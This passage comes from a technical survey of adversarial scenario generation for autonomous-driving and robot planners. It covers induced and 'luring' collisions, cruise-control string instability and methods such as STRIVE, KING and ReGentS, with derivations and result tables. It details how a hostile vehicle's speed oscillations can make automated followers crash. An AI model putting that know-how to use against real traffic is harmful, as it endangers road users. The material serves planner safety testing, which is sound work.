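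A short calculation shows why the followers can be in more danger than the attacker (own derivation). Assume that every follower obeys the formula exactly, without delay or limits on its braking, and that the attacker's speed swings slowly up and down. Each gap then oscillates around its set distance. From one gap to the next one back, the size of the swing changes by the factor

$$|G(\omega)| = \sqrt{\frac{K_p^2 + K_v^2\omega^2}{(K_p-\omega^2)^2 + K_v^2\omega^2}}$$

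where $\omega$ is the frequency of the oscillation. The factor exceeds 1 whenever $\omega^2 < 2K_p$, so sufficiently slow disturbances grow as they travel back along the line, whatever the value of $K_v$.

Suppose the factor is 1.4 and the gap behind the attacker shrinks by 4 metres at its narrowest. The next gap shrinks by 5.6 metres and the one after that by about 7.8. With a set distance of 5 metres, the first follower comes within a metre of the attacker without hitting it, but the second follower hits the first. With 9 metres, none of these vehicles collide, and with 3 metres, the first follower hits the attacker.

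In the experiments, attacks using the persistent pattern and Bayesian optimisation succeeded only at following distances of 5 metres or more, because at shorter distances the first follower hit the attacker. Free-form attacks worked best at 7 to 9 metres and worst at 11 metres or more, although at higher speeds they worked at greater distances. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues state that at 14 metres or more the controller can avoid any collision, whatever the attacker does.

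The idealised calculation explains the upper end of this range better than the lower end. At large gaps, the attacker needs bigger swings than its engine and brakes can produce. At small gaps, a gentler oscillation should work, because all the swings shrink in proportion to the gap. The persistent attacks may have been too coarse to produce one, or delays in the simulated cars may have left no time for it.

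At 20 metres per second, a car covers even the longest of these distances, 15 metres, in 0.75 seconds, whereas the two-second rule would require a gap of 40 metres. Human drivers could not safely follow so closely. In Groza's chain-collision model, the number of cars that crash has no limit once the gap is no longer than the distance a car covers during the driver's reaction time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 20 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time, twice the longest gap in the cruise-control tests.

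At 130 km/h, with two-second gaps and the same reaction time, about five cars crash in a chain in the model. If an adversary falsifies the speedometers so that everyone drives 30 km/h faster at the old spacing, more than 25 crash. Groza calculates that if speedometers could be wrong by up to half the car's speed, drivers would need about two seconds of headway plus another second for every 25 km/h.

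Most of the cruise-control collisions were not violent. For the fixed patterns, the colliding cars differed in speed by 6 to 9 km/h on average and by 25 km/h in the worst case. The tests cover only one lane and three identical controllers that respond only to the car in front. A planner that tracked two cars ahead, or steered, might withstand the manoeuvre or fail in some other way. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues leave swerving attackers and complete driving systems such as Apollo and Autoware to future work.

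They argue that automated cars are nonetheless a more attractive target than human drivers. An attacker who finds a manoeuvre that works against one automated car can repeat it against every car with the same software, and can be fairly confident of not being hit by the car behind. Human drivers are less predictable. The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not test it because they include no human drivers or models of them.

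### Luring the planner into something else

To lure the planner into a crash with another road user, the attacker only needs to know how the planner reacts. AdvSim, a search method by Wang and colleagues, changes recorded traffic and regenerates the laser-scanner data. The planner's vehicle sometimes crashes into road users whose paths the search did not change, as it does in three of the four example collisions they show. In one, it gets out of the way of a fast vehicle changing lanes behind it and hits the vehicle in front. In the other two, it hits pedestrians, and in one of these it also hits another vehicle. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier methods did not produce such crashes, but they do not report how many of their own collisions were like this.

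Two features of the set-up make the examples hard to interpret. First, the tests are open-loop, so the other road users follow their paths whatever the planner does. In another example, the planner changes lanes to avoid a reversing bus and a vehicle hits it from behind. A real driver in that vehicle might have braked. Second, the set-up includes perception, and one planner hits two pedestrians who were hidden from view. An attacker that hides a pedestrian can cause a crash without provoking any reaction. Changing the planner's response would then be a poor test of the cause, since the planner may have had no information about the pedestrian.

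Altering more vehicles did not reliably produce more collisions. Against a planner called P3, the collision rate was 32.0% with one altered vehicle, 33.5% with two and 26.9% with five. Other measures got steadily worse. From one altered vehicle to five, the average sideways acceleration in the planner's trajectories rose from 3.18 to 4.62 metres per second squared, and the accuracy score for its forecasts of others' positions fell from 45.9 to 30.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that plausible combinations of paths were harder to find when the search altered several vehicles at once.

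The scenes were also partly specific to the planner they were built for. Scenes optimised against a simpler planner, which imitated human driving directly, made P3 crash in 6.8% of cases, less often than it crashed on unaltered recordings. An attack that exploits a particular reaction can fail against a planner that reacts differently.

Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, provide a much clearer count of the luring route, though for flying robots among fixed obstacles. Their targets are planners for quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors. Such a planner finds its path by minimising a cost

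$$f(x,a) = w_d\,J_d(x) + w_c\,J_c(x,a)$$

in which $x$ describes the path and $a$ the positions of the obstacles. The first term favours smooth paths and the second keeps them away from obstacles. The adversary is another robot, so the planner treats it as one more obstacle. By moving, it changes $a$, and with it the problem that the planner has to solve.

The adversary tries to make that problem hard to solve. The planner moves downhill on its cost function step by step, and progress is slow if the function is much steeper in one direction than in another. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature at the solution, measures this imbalance. The planner can also get stuck in a poor solution, for example when an obstacle on one side and the adversary on the other push its path in opposite directions.

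The adversary cannot see the cost function. It can only watch how far the target turns from its normal course, and it treats a large turn as a sign of a difficult problem. Vemprala and Kapoor first used Bayesian optimisation to find positions that produce large turns. For the main experiments they replaced it with a faster rule, which extrapolates the target's latest turn and tries to place the adversary opposite whatever caused that turn. The adversary flies no faster than its target, and both know the map.

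The table shows the outcomes of 100 trials per setting on a map crowded with obstacles. The "conservative" settings put more weight on avoiding collisions. L-BFGS and SLSQP are algorithms for minimising the cost function.

| Planner and setting | Reached goal, no adversary | Reached goal, adversary present | Hit an obstacle, adversary present | Hit the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, default | 98 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
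| Loco, conservative | 99 | 53 | 45 | 2 |
| Fast (L-BFGS), default | 84 | 11 | 86 | 3 |
| Fast (L-BFGS), conservative | 100 | 52 | 46 | 2 |
| Fast (SLSQP), default | 88 | 16 | 82 | 2 |
| Fast (SLSQP), conservative | 100 | 44 | 48 | 8 |

With an adversary present, the target collided in 414 of 600 trials, and in 397 of those it hit an obstacle. Without one, it hit obstacles in 31 of 600. When another robot instead crossed the map in a random straight line, the target still reached its goal 90% of the time. Most of the crashes therefore depended on where the adversary went, rather than on its mere presence.

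Vemprala and Kapoor also tested the attack without the safety radius that had kept the adversary at a distance. The target then hit the adversary in 77% of trials and an obstacle in 21%, whereas with the radius most collisions were induced.

The effect may be much weaker in driving. The obstacles never move, the robots have no lanes or traffic rules, and the target keeps a constant speed, so it cannot slow down as a cautious driver would. Vemprala and Kapoor attribute the failures to step-by-step optimisation in general, and suggest that planners that choose from a set of ready-made manoeuvres might avoid the problem.

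Penalizing an attacker for its own failures can replace a safety radius. FailMaker, the method in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019), gives each attacker a personal reward for driving well and an adversarial reward if the planner fails. In the driving experiment, the personal reward was for staying near the middle of the road and arriving promptly, and an attacker that rammed the planner would lose it.

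Wachi tested this in AirSim, a 3D simulator, on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. The planner followed a set path and moved away from the nearest attacker whenever one came too close. With one attacker, the planner failed in 78.1% of 1,000 episodes and the attacker failed in 2.8%. When the attacker had only the adversarial reward, both failed in 98.0%, presumably because the attacker drove straight at the planner.

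In at least 75.3% of episodes, therefore, the planner failed and the attacker did not. The attackers also tried to make the planner arrive very late, and the failure rates do not separate crashes from delays, so this figure is not a count of induced collisions. Wachi does show one crash that clearly fits the luring route, in which an attacker gets the planner to hit a rock without touching anything itself. The planner's rules, as he describes them, make it avoid other vehicles but not rocks, so the attacker only had to come close on the side away from the rock.

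The two rewards were not enough by themselves. With a single attacker trained on them alone, the planner failed in 5.4% of episodes, compared with 3.4% when the other car was not adversarial. An attacker learns little from a reward that arrives only after a rare failure, so Wachi spread the reward over the moments that probably mattered and drew more of the training examples from episodes in which the planner had failed.

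When there are several attackers, the method must also determine which ones to reward. FailMaker reruns the simulation with the planner and one attacker at a time. Any attacker that makes the planner fail on its own is a class 1 contributor. FailMaker then tests the remaining attackers in pairs to find class 2 contributors, and so on. Because it adds vehicles to an empty road instead of removing them from a full one, it correctly credits both attackers when either would have been enough to cause the failure. Ten attackers require 10 reruns for class 1 and up to 45 for class 2.

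This procedure fits the luring route better than the intermediary route. If an attacker makes a second car brake in front of the planner, a rerun without the second car produces no crash, and the attacker appears to have contributed nothing. The pair might still qualify as class 2, but only if the second car is also a learning vehicle. Wachi also gives more reward to contributors close to the planner, but on the intermediary route the attacker may be some distance away.

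### Rewarding influence on others

A more direct way to encourage induced collisions is to reward them more than direct hits. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) give the attacker 1 point if only the planner crashes, 0.5 if both do, and −1 if only the attacker does. An attacker that can be sure of a direct hit should therefore try for an induced collision only if it would succeed more than half the time, or more often still if the attempt puts the attacker at risk. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the planner earned less reward on a simulated highway when their attackers were present, but they do not break the crashes down by type, so it is unknown whether the higher reward for induced collisions changed the attackers' behaviour.

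The attacker still receives any reward of this kind only when the crash happens. To cause a crash through another vehicle, it first has to make that vehicle react, and it would learn faster if it were also rewarded for that step. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) develops such a reward for settings where robots or game characters work as a team towards a shared goal, and one member turns adversarial and tries to mislead the rest.

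An obvious measure of influence is mutual information, which is high when knowing one agent's action makes another's easier to predict. It is flawed as a reward because it is symmetric. A car that brakes whenever it sees that its neighbour is about to brake scores highly without having influenced the neighbour. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker will tend to react to other cars in this way instead of influencing them, since it can change its own behaviour more easily than theirs.

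Their alternative counts influence in one direction only. In simplified notation, the attacker's reward at each step is

$$r_t = r^{adv}_t + \lambda \sum_i s\big(\bar p_{i,t+1},\, a^{target}_{i,t+1}\big)$$

The first term is the attacker's ordinary reward for the team's failure. For each victim $i$, a neural network trained on observations of the victims predicts the victim's next action. The method averages this prediction over all the actions the attacker might currently take to get $\bar p_i$. The function $s$ measures how well this average matches a target action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of influence relative to the ordinary reward. The averaging prevents the attacker from earning influence reward merely by matching its action to what a victim was going to do anyway.

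A second learning agent chooses the target actions by trying out actions for the victims and keeping those that lead to the worst result for the team. Without it, the attacker could earn reward for provoking harmless reactions. In traffic, the target action for an intermediary might be braking hard with the planner close behind. The attacker would start earning reward once that braking became likely, well before any collision.

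Li and colleagues tested the method on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place and on 12 simulated tasks, but not on driving. It did more damage than the competing attacks in 10 of the simulated tasks. In the robot trials, only this attack drew another robot away to join the adversary. In a battle from the computer game StarCraft II, the adversary drew some of its teammates off course, so the team met the enemy in two separate groups and lost.

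Rewarding influence in only one direction seems to matter. In one simulated task, a version that rewarded influence in both directions did worse than an attack with no influence term. But the victims in these tests had learned to rely on one another, which makes one hostile member of the group unusually effective. Drivers don't coordinate this way, and most try to keep enough distance that another driver's behaviour has little effect on them. The nearest equivalent on the road is probably a line of cars on cruise control, where each car automatically follows close behind the one ahead.

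## Why optimising all vehicles together opens the indirect route

A gradient search through a traffic model whose vehicles respond to one another needs no special reward for influencing other cars. The derivative includes the effect of each vehicle's behaviour on every other vehicle's path, so the search can change one car to shift another. STRIVE, the method of Rempe and colleagues, adjusts all the vehicles around the planner in this way. Its formulas show how joint optimisation makes induced collisions possible, and why STRIVE's weights lead it to adjust mainly the vehicle that hits the planner.

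### How STRIVE represents a scene

STRIVE starts from eight-second excerpts of nuScenes and keeps only the cars and trucks. The first two seconds stay as recorded, and the search changes the next six. A traffic model represents what each vehicle is about to do as a latent vector of 32 numbers, and the search edits those numbers rather than editing positions directly.

The traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into latent vectors and expand them again. Its prior network takes the map and the first two seconds of motion and outputs a normal distribution for each vehicle's latent vector. Vectors near the centre of this distribution represent ordinary driving in that situation, while those far from it represent driving that is rare in the training data.

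The decoder turns all the latent vectors into trajectories together, half a second at a time. For each pair of vehicles, it computes a message from one to the other using their latent vectors, their motion so far, the map around them and their relative position. It combines each vehicle's incoming messages by keeping the largest value in each component. It uses the result to compute the vehicle's acceleration and the change in its rate of turn, which the kinematic bicycle model converts into a new position. The decoder then computes new messages for the next half-second.

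These messages let the cars react to each other. If a car slows down, the car behind it receives different messages half a second later and should usually slow down too, because following cars did so in the recordings.

The planner under test needs a place in this exchange, because otherwise the other vehicles would drive as if it were absent. STRIVE treats the planner as a black box, so it gives the planner a latent vector of its own, $z_{plan}$, from which the decoder produces an estimate $\hat Y$ of the planner's trajectory. This estimate is the planner's stand-in. In each of 200 rounds, STRIVE decodes the scene, runs the real planner through the resulting traffic, and adjusts $z_{plan}$ to bring the stand-in closer to what the planner did:

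$$\min_{z_{plan}}\; \lVert \hat Y - Y^{plan}\rVert^2 - \alpha \log p(z_{plan}\mid X, M)$$

Here $X$ is the past motion of all the vehicles and $M$ is the map. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.00001, so the second term constrains the stand-in only very weakly to ordinary driving. At the end of the search, the stand-in was on average 1.23 metres from the real planner when the planner reacted to traffic, and 0.28 metres from it when the planner replayed a recorded drive.

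### The four terms of the attack

In the same round, STRIVE adjusts the latent vectors of the $N$ other vehicles:

$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_N}\; L_{adv}+L_{prior}+L_{init}+L_{coll}$$

The adversarial term pulls vehicles towards the stand-in:

$$L_{adv}=\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\delta_{i,t}\,\lVert y_{i,t}-\hat y_t\rVert^2,\qquad \delta_{i,t}=\frac{e^{-\lVert y_{i,t}-\hat y_t\rVert}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s} e^{-\lVert y_{j,s}-\hat y_s\rVert}}$$

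where $y_{i,t}$ is the position of vehicle $i$ at time $t$ and $\hat y_t$ is that of the stand-in. The weights $\delta$ add up to 1 over all vehicles and times, and each extra metre of distance divides a weight by about 2.7. Suppose that one vehicle comes within 5 metres of the stand-in, another comes within 8 metres, and every other distance is much larger. The two closest approaches then get weights of about 0.95 and 0.05. The nearest vehicle dominates, but the others keep a small share.

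The next two terms keep the traffic plausible. Both use a second weight, $\gamma$:

$$\gamma_i = 1-\sum_t\delta_{i,t}$$

$$L_{prior}=-\frac1N\sum_i\gamma_i\log p(z_i\mid X,M),\qquad L_{init}=\frac1N\sum_i\gamma_i\,\lVert z_i-z_i^{init}\rVert^2$$

$L_{prior}$ penalises unlikely driving, and $L_{init}$ penalises departures from $z_i^{init}$, the latent vector that reproduces the recorded drive. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.05 for the nearest vehicle and 0.95 for the other, so the nearest vehicle can drive unusually with little penalty while the other has to stay close to normal. Rempe and colleagues added this weighting because the recordings contain no collisions, and a strong prior made it hard for any vehicle to hit the planner.

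$\gamma$ adjusts the weight of each penalty between a lower and an upper limit. The weight on unlikely driving ranges from 0.005 for a vehicle about to collide to 1 for a distant one, and the weight on departures from the recording ranges from 0.05 to 0.5.

The last term, $L_{coll}$, penalises vehicles that leave the drivable area or overlap. To detect overlaps, STRIVE covers each vehicle with five discs. If $d$ is the smallest distance between the disc centres of two vehicles and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the radii of their discs, the penalty for the pair at one moment is

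$$1-\frac{d}{r_i+r_j}\quad\text{if } d\le r_i+r_j,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

STRIVE averages this penalty over all pairs of non-ego vehicles. The vehicles may therefore hit the planner but not one another.

### Results from 2021, and the solution stage

Rempe and colleagues attacked a simple rule-based planner that they wrote for the purpose. It predicted that the other vehicles would follow their lanes, picked the path that covered the most ground at a low estimated risk of collision, and replanned five times a second. It could not change lanes. They kept the 496 of 1,200 excerpts in which a crash looked achievable. The planner crashed in 27.4% of these after the attack, compared with 1.2% before it. A planner that only replayed the recorded drive crashed in 43.7%.

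The STRIVE paper also compares its attack with one that steered a single pre-chosen car using only the bicycle model. In 139 scenes where both attacks made the replaying planner crash, the colliding car's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with the simpler attack. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint control, because the simpler attack lacked both the extra vehicles and the learned traffic model.

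A crash that nothing could have prevented is of little use to engineers. STRIVE therefore runs a second optimisation, the solution stage, which adjusts the other vehicles' latent vectors to preserve their adversarial trajectories and adjusts $z_{plan}$ to avoid all collisions while driving plausibly. It follows the ego vehicle for two seconds beyond the end of the scene, so it rejects paths that only postpone the crash. The solution stage found a collision-free path in 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes, or roughly 118 of 136.

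To check these labels, Rempe and colleagues tried many settings of the rule-based planner on the generated scenes. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided the crash in scenes where the solution stage had succeeded, and 11.8% did in scenes where it had failed, so a failed search does not prove that a crash was unavoidable. A successful search can also mislead, because the solution stage has access to the whole future. In one scene, it avoids a crash in a roundabout by not entering, before there is any sign of an attack.

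The fixed trajectories add another difficulty for induced collisions. If a car swerved because the planner had braked, the solution stage tries to keep the swerve even after removing the braking. It can find a path through that particular traffic, but if the other driver had reacted to the change, the planner might have had more or less room.

### The indirect route in the derivative

The chain rule shows what the search can use to reduce $L_{adv}$ (own derivation). With the weights $\delta$ held fixed for one step, the derivative with respect to vehicle $i$'s latent vector is

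$$\frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial z_i}=2\sum_{j}\sum_t\delta_{j,t}\,(y_{j,t}-\hat y_t)^{\top}\left(\frac{\partial y_{j,t}}{\partial z_i}-\frac{\partial\hat y_t}{\partial z_i}\right)$$

When $j=i$, the derivative $\partial y_{j,t}/\partial z_i$ measures vehicle $i$'s effect on its own path, which is all that a direct attack needs. When $j\ne i$, it measures vehicle $i$'s effect on another vehicle's path. This opens the intermediary route, because the search can change $i$ so that $j$ moves towards the planner. The derivative $\partial\hat y_t/\partial z_i$ measures vehicle $i$'s effect on the planner's stand-in. This opens the luring route, because the search can change $i$ so that the planner moves towards $j$.

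Both effects depend on the messages in the decoder. Without them, each latent vector would move only its own vehicle, and joint optimisation would amount to many separate direct attacks. The solution stage gives practical evidence of this coupling. Rempe and colleagues explain that they cannot simply freeze the other vehicles' latent vectors there, because changing $z_{plan}$ can still alter their trajectories through the messages.

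Rempe and colleagues do not write this derivative out, but their comparison with the simpler attack implies that gradients flow through the stand-in. The simpler attack has no stand-in, so to estimate how a reactive planner responds, it would have to rerun the planner for many small changes. They found this about 40 times slower and describe the stand-in as the differentiable approximation that makes the reruns unnecessary.

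However, the derivative includes the traffic model's prediction of the planner's reaction, which may differ from the planner's actual reaction. The matching step aligns the stand-in's position with the planner's, but not how it responds to changes. The replaying planner is the extreme case, since it never reacts, yet its stand-in can still shift when a neighbour's latent vector changes. The search may then produce a crash scenario that depends on a swerve the real planner never makes. The next run of the planner reveals the error, and the matching step moves the stand-in back.

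The way vehicles combine messages can also block the indirect route. Each vehicle keeps only the largest value in each component of the messages it receives, so a message that isn't the largest in any component has no effect, and neither does a small change to it. In dense traffic, a car two places ahead of the intermediary might therefore have a derivative of exactly zero, even though a large enough change in its driving would still have an effect.

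### A simplified model (own arithmetic)

Reduce the problem to two numbers. Vehicle $j$, the collider, must shift by 10 units to hit the planner. It can shift itself by $z_j$. Vehicle $i$, the helper, can change its own behaviour by $z_i$, which makes the collider shift by a further $b z_i$. The search minimises

$$(z_j+b z_i-10)^2+g_j z_j^2+g_i z_i^2$$

where $g_j$ and $g_i$ are the penalties on unusual behaviour and $b$ measures how strongly the collider reacts to the helper.

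| Setting | Collider's own change $z_j$ | Helper's change $z_i$ | Shift that the helper causes | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0.5$, both penalties 1 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| $b=0.5$, $g_j=0.1$ and $g_i=0.9$ | 8.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| $b=0$, both penalties 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

With equal penalties, the helper produces a fifth of the collider's movement. The second row imitates STRIVE's weighting, with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.1 for the collider and 0.9 for the helper. The crash is now much closer, but the helper's share falls below 3%. In the last row, the vehicles don't react to each other, and the helper does nothing.

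Setting the derivatives to zero gives $z_i/z_j=b\,g_j/g_i$, so the helper causes more of the movement than the collider only if $b^2>g_i/g_j$. With equal penalties, $b$ must exceed 1. It must exceed 3 with the STRIVE-like weights, and 14 at the limits of STRIVE's penalty on unlikely driving, 0.005 and 1. Reactions that strong are conceivable in traffic, for example when slight braking by one car makes the next one change lanes, but they are probably uncommon.

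The real weights also change during the search. As the collider gets closer to the planner, its $\delta$ rises and its $\gamma$ falls, so it gains more freedom and the search focuses on it more.

Rempe and colleagues tested versions of STRIVE without some of these terms, which offers a rough check. Both versions compared below lacked $L_{init}$ and differed only in whether they used $\gamma$. Each average covers the crashes that version produced.

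| Measure | With $\gamma$ | Without $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a crash | 34.6% | 30.5% |
| Average acceleration of the colliding vehicle | 1.40 m/s² | 1.34 m/s² |
| Average acceleration of the other vehicles | 0.41 m/s² | 0.40 m/s² |

On average, the other vehicles drove no less calmly without $\gamma$, which suggests that equal weights did not make them contribute much more to causing the crash. But a nuScenes scene contains about 11 vehicles, so one could brake hard with little effect on the average.

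When Rempe and colleagues also removed $\delta$, so that every vehicle tried to reach the planner at every moment, crashes rose to 45.9% of scenes. The other vehicles' average acceleration rose to 1.07 m/s², and the solution stage found a way to avoid only 58.1% of the crashes. Many vehicles were now attacking at once, which is very different from one vehicle exploiting another's reaction.

Distance also makes a vehicle less likely to serve as a helper. In the full method, large changes to latent vectors were much more common among vehicles within 10 metres of the planner than among those farther away. The attacker in the earlier three-car example was at least 17 metres ahead of the planner, a distance at which STRIVE would seldom change a vehicle's latent vector much.

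### The induced crashes that STRIVE found

STRIVE produced some induced collisions. Rempe and colleagues observed several cases in which a vehicle ahead of the planner braked suddenly, the planner braked too, and another vehicle hit the planner from behind. They call these "second-order effects" and attribute them to optimising all the vehicles together. Videos on the project's website show three such crashes. All the cases they describe follow the luring route. They say that an adversary can also provoke other vehicles, but they give no example, and they do not count induced crashes of either kind.

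It is doubtful that the search found these crashes through the indirect derivatives. A car that brakes in front of the planner reduces the distance between them, so $L_{adv}$ favours the manoeuvre as a direct attack. If the planner then stops in time but the car behind it does not, the direct attack has failed and the induced collision is a by-product.

Rempe and colleagues treated such crashes as a nuisance. They set $\delta$ to zero for any vehicle behind the planner, which stops the search from pulling it forward. After seeing the second-order effects, they added a penalty, $L_{plan}$, for collisions between the planner and those vehicles. They also left crashes from behind out of the scenes they later used to tune the planner. Their reason is sensible, since the following driver is often negligent, but these measures work against the only kind of induced collision they document.

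These rules still allow the intermediary route, because a vehicle ahead of the planner or beside it can be the collider. But the weights suit this route badly, because STRIVE relaxes the limits on the vehicle near the planner, which would be the intermediary, and holds the more distant attacker close to normal driving. A fair test of how a planner copes with induced danger needs an intermediary that drives close to normally and an attacker with looser limits.

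### KING: control of every vehicle, a cost for one

KING, the method of Hanselmann and colleagues, also adjusts every other vehicle in the scene. It sets steering and acceleration at 80 time steps for one, two or four vehicles, so the largest search involves 640 numbers. The cost is

$$C=\min_i\frac1T\sum_t d_{0i}(t)\;-\;\lambda\min\Big(\min_{i,j,t}d_{ij}(t),\,\tau\Big)\;+\;\mu R$$

where $d_{0i}$ is the gap between the ego vehicle and vehicle $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the gap between two of the other vehicles. The middle term pushes the closest pair of them apart whenever their gap is smaller than a safety margin $\tau$, and $R$ is a penalty for approaching the edge of the road. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights.

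KING's first term counts only the vehicle with the smallest average distance to the planner. Hanselmann and colleagues chose this to discourage several vehicles from leaving their paths to hit the planner together. STRIVE's $\delta$ has a similar purpose but still gives the other vehicles a small weight.

The vehicles also follow fixed lists of actions and do not react to one another, so within a run no vehicle can cause a crash through another's reaction. The search may change a car's actions in the next round to keep it away from its neighbour, but the optimiser is then coordinating the cars in a way that no driver could on the road.

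Luring is still physically possible, because the planner does react. Whether the search can aim for this depends on which derivatives it uses. For the collision cost $C_{col}$, the first term of $C$, the derivative with respect to the actions $a^i$ of vehicle $i$ has two parts:

$$\frac{dC_{col}}{da^i}=\frac{\partial C_{col}}{\partial s^i}\frac{\partial s^i}{\partial a^i}+\frac{\partial C_{col}}{\partial s^0}\frac{\partial s^0}{\partial a^i}$$

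Here $s^i$ is the motion of vehicle $i$ and $s^0$ is that of the ego vehicle. Hanselmann and colleagues call the first part the direct path, in which the action moves the vehicle and so changes its distance to the planner. They call the second part the indirect path, in which the vehicle's movement changes what the planner observes and therefore how the planner drives.

KING computes only the direct path, which is zero for every vehicle except the nearest. The search therefore has no information about how moving a potential helper could cause a crash. The only terms that act on the helper keep it on the road and away from the other vehicles. Including the indirect path would provide some of the missing information, because it would capture how moving the helper sends the planner towards the nearest vehicle.

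Hanselmann and colleagues leave out the indirect path because it takes a lot of computation and is unavailable for planners that drive from simulated camera images, which CARLA cannot differentiate. For a planner that allowed both options, they compared including the path with leaving it out, using 80 scenes per setting and 180 seconds of computing time per scene.

| Adversarial vehicles | Crashes found, direct path only | Crashes found, both paths |
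|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.25% | 78.75% |
| 2 | 82.50% | 72.50% |
| 4 | 78.75% | 76.25% |

The direct path did better in every setting, but it also allowed more attempts. A round took 1.90 seconds on average with the direct path and 3.27 seconds with both paths, so the direct path allowed about 95 rounds in the same time as 55 with both. The comparison shows that ignoring the planner's reaction saves time against this planner, but not that the reaction is useless to an attacker. The difference was smallest with four vehicles, where there are the most potential helpers, but it was only two scenes out of 80, and it was larger with two vehicles than with one.

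Adding vehicles did not make KING more successful. Each added vehicle has to stay on the road and clear of the others, but at most one vehicle contributes to the collision cost. Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline when AdvSim altered five vehicles instead of one.

Hanselmann and colleagues hypothesise, without giving an argument, that the indirect path will matter more as planners become more robust. The reason is probably that a search with only the direct path steers the attacker towards the planner's route from the last run. This works if the planner hardly evades, because it will take much the same route again. If it evades well, the attacker has to anticipate the evasion, either to hit the planner or to make it hit another vehicle. If this is right, KING's shortcut works best on planners that a direct attack can beat, and is less useful on those that induced collisions would test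 better.

### ReGentS: exact gradients and fewer candidates

In *ReGentS*, Yin, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt KING for recorded traffic with up to 32 vehicles per scene. Their simulator, Waymax, is based on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and is differentiable end to end, so they could compute the exact gradient of the cost, including the path through the planner that KING leaves out.

KING's cost has two problems. First, the search tends to stay with whichever vehicle it initially picks as the nearest. In one scene, it fixed on a stopped car from the first round, although a car turning at the intersection could have produced a more useful crash. Second, the cost averages distance over the whole run, so the search may pull a vehicle back towards the planner after the moment when they could have met.

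KING sometimes steers cars ahead of the planner away from it, which geometry explains (own derivation). If a car's heading makes an angle $\theta$ with the line from the planner to the car, the car moves away along that line at $v\cos\theta$, so increasing $\theta$ makes it move away more slowly. When the car already points slightly outward from that line, increasing $\theta$ turns it further outward, so the gradient produces a swerve when braking would have been enough.

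ReGentS cancels the steering update when a car stays in this position for more than a set share of the time steps. Its attack also excludes vehicles that never move and those that spend most of the original scene in a 45-degree zone behind the planner. Yin and colleagues exclude the second group because a planner often can't avoid being hit from behind.

Yin and colleagues tested ReGentS and KING on 200 scenes. The planner crashed in 25.5% of them without an attack, so the comparison uses the other 149. ReGentS caused a crash in 90 of these (60.40%) and KING in 73 (48.99%). They did not test the changes separately, so it is unknown how much the exact gradients contributed.

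They also did not report which crashes were induced, and some that look induced could be artefacts. The background vehicles follow lists of actions, as in KING, so if the planner brakes for the attacker, an excluded car behind may run into it without slowing down. Yin and colleagues count contact with any background vehicle as a success, so this crash would count too.

### Exploiting a reaction or arranging a collision

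Controlling all vehicles together is neither necessary nor sufficient for an induced collision. In D4+, the search controls only the lead car but still makes two followers collide. KING controls every vehicle except the planner's, but its vehicles don't react to one another and its helpers get no collision signal. An efficient search needs vehicles that react and a score or gradient that credits the attacker for the reaction.

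Joint control also lets the search make the intermediary collude, which cannot happen when it controls only a single attacker. The search can use the attacker to provoke a normal reaction from the intermediary, but it can also make the intermediary drive into the planner. The intermediary is then a second attacker, like the squat car in the insurance frauds described earlier, and the planner faces behaviour that is unlikely from an uninvolved driver.

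The latent vectors make it possible to separate the two (own analysis). For small changes, the shift in the path of vehicle $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta y_j\approx\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial z_i}\Delta z_i+\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial z_j}\Delta z_j$$

The first part is the same driver's reaction to different behaviour by vehicle $i$, and the second is the effect of replacing the driver. In the simplified model with equal penalties, the reaction accounts for 1.1 units of movement and the replacement for 4.4. With STRIVE-like weights, the figures are 0.2 and 8.9, so the movement is almost entirely collusion.

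A search for exploitable reactions would hold $z_j$ at its original value and let only $z_i$ change. In the simplified model with $b=0.5$, the collider then shifts by only 2 units when the penalty on the attacker is 1, and by 7.1 when the penalty is 0.1. The crash is harder to produce this way because all the unusual driving has to come from the attacker.

The same idea can be used to test crashes that a joint search has already found. The tester resets the intermediary's latent vector to its original value, keeps the attacker's, decodes the scene again and reruns the planner. If the planner still crashes, the attack exploited the intermediary's ordinary reaction; otherwise, the crash depended on the change to the intermediary's latent vector. On the luring route, the tester resets the vector of the vehicle that collides with the planner.

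Rempe and colleagues do not report such a test for their second-order crashes, so it is unclear whether the cars behind the planner braked as they would have anyway. On their website, they describe the crashes as caused by several adversaries acting together, so collusion is possible.

A latent vector can represent an impatient driver as well as a hostile one, and a planner should cope with impatient drivers. A tester could therefore let the intermediary's vector vary within the range to which the prior network assigns high probability.

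STRIVE's decoder complicates even this version of the test because the messages between vehicles include their latent vectors, which describe what each vehicle will do over the next six seconds. An intermediary in the model can therefore start responding to the attacker's braking before the attacker brakes. Restoring the intermediary's own vector does not prevent this. To rule this out, the tester would have to rerun the attacker's finished trajectory with a traffic model in which each vehicle responds only to what the others have already done.

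## Who caused the crash, and could the planner have avoided it

An engineer who finds an induced crash has to decide whether the planner needs changing. The crash should count against the planner only if the tester can trace it to the attacker and the reaction the attacker provoked, the planner could have avoided it, and the intermediary behaved as a real driver might.

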